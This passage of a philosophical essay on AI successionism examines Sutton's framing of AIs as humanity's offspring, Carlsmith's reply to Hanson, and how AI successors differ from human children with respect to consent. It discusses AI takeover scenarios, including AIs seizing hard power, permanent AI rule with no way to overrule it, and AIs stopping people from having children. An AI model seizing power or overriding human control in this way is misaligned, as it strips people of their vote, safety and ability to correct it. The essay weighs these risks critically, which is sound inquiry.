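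Religious toleration would have appalled most Europeans a thousand years ago, and people a thousand years from now will probably believe things that would appal us. We don't think our descendants need our permission to discard our values, so a successionist can fairly ask why AIs would need it.

### Does it help to call AIs our children?

Richard Sutton says we should be proud of AIs. In his conversation with Patel, he described four stages in the history of the universe: dust, stars, planets with life, and now designed beings. In his account, people, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, while AIs are designed and will design other AIs. He thinks people can choose to see AIs as offspring, though he found it odd that anyone could choose something they feel so strongly about.

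Patel points out that people would worry about handing power even to human descendants if those descendants were Nazis, so kinship is no reason to trust someone with power. Parents can love a violent son and still keep him out of their home. Sutton's idea of choosing one's kin has a familiar precedent in adoption. But adoption mainly gives the parents duties to the child. Although a couple can adopt without their neighbours' consent, they have no right to promise the child other people's property.

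Sutton's contrast between replication and design also weakens the comparison with children. People don't much blame parents for a child's temperament, because parents don't choose it. If AI developers design their successors, they are responsible for the result in a way that parents aren't. If they can't control how the AIs turn out, as often seems to be the case today, they are handing power to something they don't understand, which was Patel's worry.

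When Patel proposed giving AIs good values, Sutton asked whether there were any that everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said people still teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm.

Sutton also warned against entitlement, the idea that because we were here first, things should always go our way. That is good advice for people planning the next million years, but much less convincing when addressed to people who want to stay alive and keep their vote. The Aboriginal Tasmanians were also there first, and few people now would call their wish to keep their country entitlement.

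### Carlsmith's reply to Hanson

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds to Hanson in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. As he reconstructs the argument, people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to kill everyone or seize power, and more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false and attributes the extra fear to prejudice against outsiders. Hanson has written that "hate" and "intolerance" aren't too strong for it.

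Carlsmith takes the charge of prejudice seriously, but says that some differences are good reasons for fear. It isn't bigoted, for example, to fear someone who likes murdering people and is gaining power. The people Hanson criticizes are afraid of what AIs might do. They mostly don't care that AIs would be made of silicon, and many would want a happy AI to be treated well.

Hanson expects AIs to behave much like us, because developers will shape them to fill human roles and because laws and incentives will restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson moves too quickly from AIs fitting into the economy to AIs having human values. A fraudster, for example, can fit into an office without sharing their colleagues' values. Carlsmith also doubts that laws protecting people would still hold once AIs had most of the hard power.

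A commenter on the essay defends another of Hanson's points, that AIs might not act as a single group. The commenter argues that clever people could unite against everyone else but never do, because they have little else in common. Such disunity among AIs would make a coordinated takeover less likely, but it may not protect people much. The sheep farmers, sealers and convicts who came to Tasmania had no common plan either, and the Aboriginal population still collapsed.

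Hanson claims that people a few centuries from now will care about nothing that we would find worthwhile, even if we thought carefully about it, and he treats this as a reason to worry less about AIs. Carlsmith replies that if Hanson is right, anyone who wants the future to be good should worry about human descendants too, and try harder to influence what they value.

That sounds domineering, and Carlsmith imagines Hanson asking whether we're glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. We are, but nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, including, in Carlsmith's example, beings whose only aim is to create as much suffering as possible. Our gladness is therefore no better evidence that the process was good than the approval of the conqueror's grandchildren.

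Carlsmith would instead ask what the Greeks would think. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, and he agreed, he would be glad he hadn't prevented later generations from abolishing it. Hanson can't easily say this, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. If Hanson is right, Aristotle might think it over and still be horrified by us. But then it is unclear why anyone should follow the Greeks in not trying to control the future.

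Carlsmith's reply shows that Hanson's forecast gives us no reason to welcome successors whose values we would reject. It doesn't establish how much control over later generations is too much, and Carlsmith admits that the idea of controlling them makes him uneasy. He wants to leave future people room to improve on our values.

### Which features of children could AIs share?

Human children differ from AI successors in at least four ways that might matter for consent.

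First, people choose to have children. About 130 million babies are born each year, and no company decides what they will be like. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate, since nearly half of all pregnancies are unintended, and people without children never agreed to live among other people's children, who will one day outvote them. The same could be true of AIs if each family decided for itself whether to have artificial children, as in the final generation that Shiller imagines, but not if a laboratory created a successor for everybody.

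Generations also overlap. Children depend on adults for nearly two decades and then share power with them for several more, so old and young have time to influence each other. Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rose from about a quarter of adults in 1996 to about 70 percent in the early 2020s, too fast for the deaths of older people to explain it. Many people changed their minds, often after a son, daughter or friend came out. This is some evidence against Hanson's view that argument and reflection contribute little to changes in values.

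AIs already exist alongside people, and this overlap could continue indefinitely. But a company can copy an AI a million times in an afternoon, far faster than a human generation can grow. Under permanent AI control, people would also keep living alongside their successors without any way to overrule them.

Old people already live partly at the mercy of the young, as a successionist might point out. But the young expect to be old one day, which gives them a selfish reason to protect pensions and the rights of the frail. No AI will ever become an elderly human. Hanson could answer that today's AIs will eventually be obsolete, so they too would want strong protections for minds that had fallen behind. Those protections might cover humans, but AIs could just as easily protect only old AIs.

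The third difference is that children inherit human needs and feelings. Whatever our descendants believe in 500 years, they will need clean air and food, and most of them will probably love their children. An AI doesn't need air or food, so it could ruin both without harming itself. It might learn to care about them from human writing, and a mind copied from a living person would probably care already, but nobody can yet reliably check whether either does.

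People who share our nature can still be dangerous, however. The settlers who shot Aboriginal Tasmanians could feel pain and grief, and so could the Nazis in Patel's example. But human societies can recover from terrible values. Within a generation of 1945, West Germany was a stable democracy, largely run by people who had grown up under Hitler. Other countries had to defeat Germany in war before that recovery could start, and under permanent AI rule there would be no other countries to do this.

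Finally, children don't normally kill the old to make room for themselves. Hanson asks how sure we are that, if culture changed much faster, human descendants would be much less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations. History is somewhat reassuring. Change sped up enormously after 1800, and over the same period many countries introduced state pensions and people began to live far longer. But in August 1966, early in China's Cultural Revolution, students at a girls' school in Beijing beat their deputy head, Bian Zhongyun, to death.

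An AI successor could share this last feature if it waited for people to die naturally and never discouraged them from having children. But some people would then almost certainly have them, and the AIs would have to share the world with each new generation, much as human generations share it with each other now, or find some way to stop people from having children.
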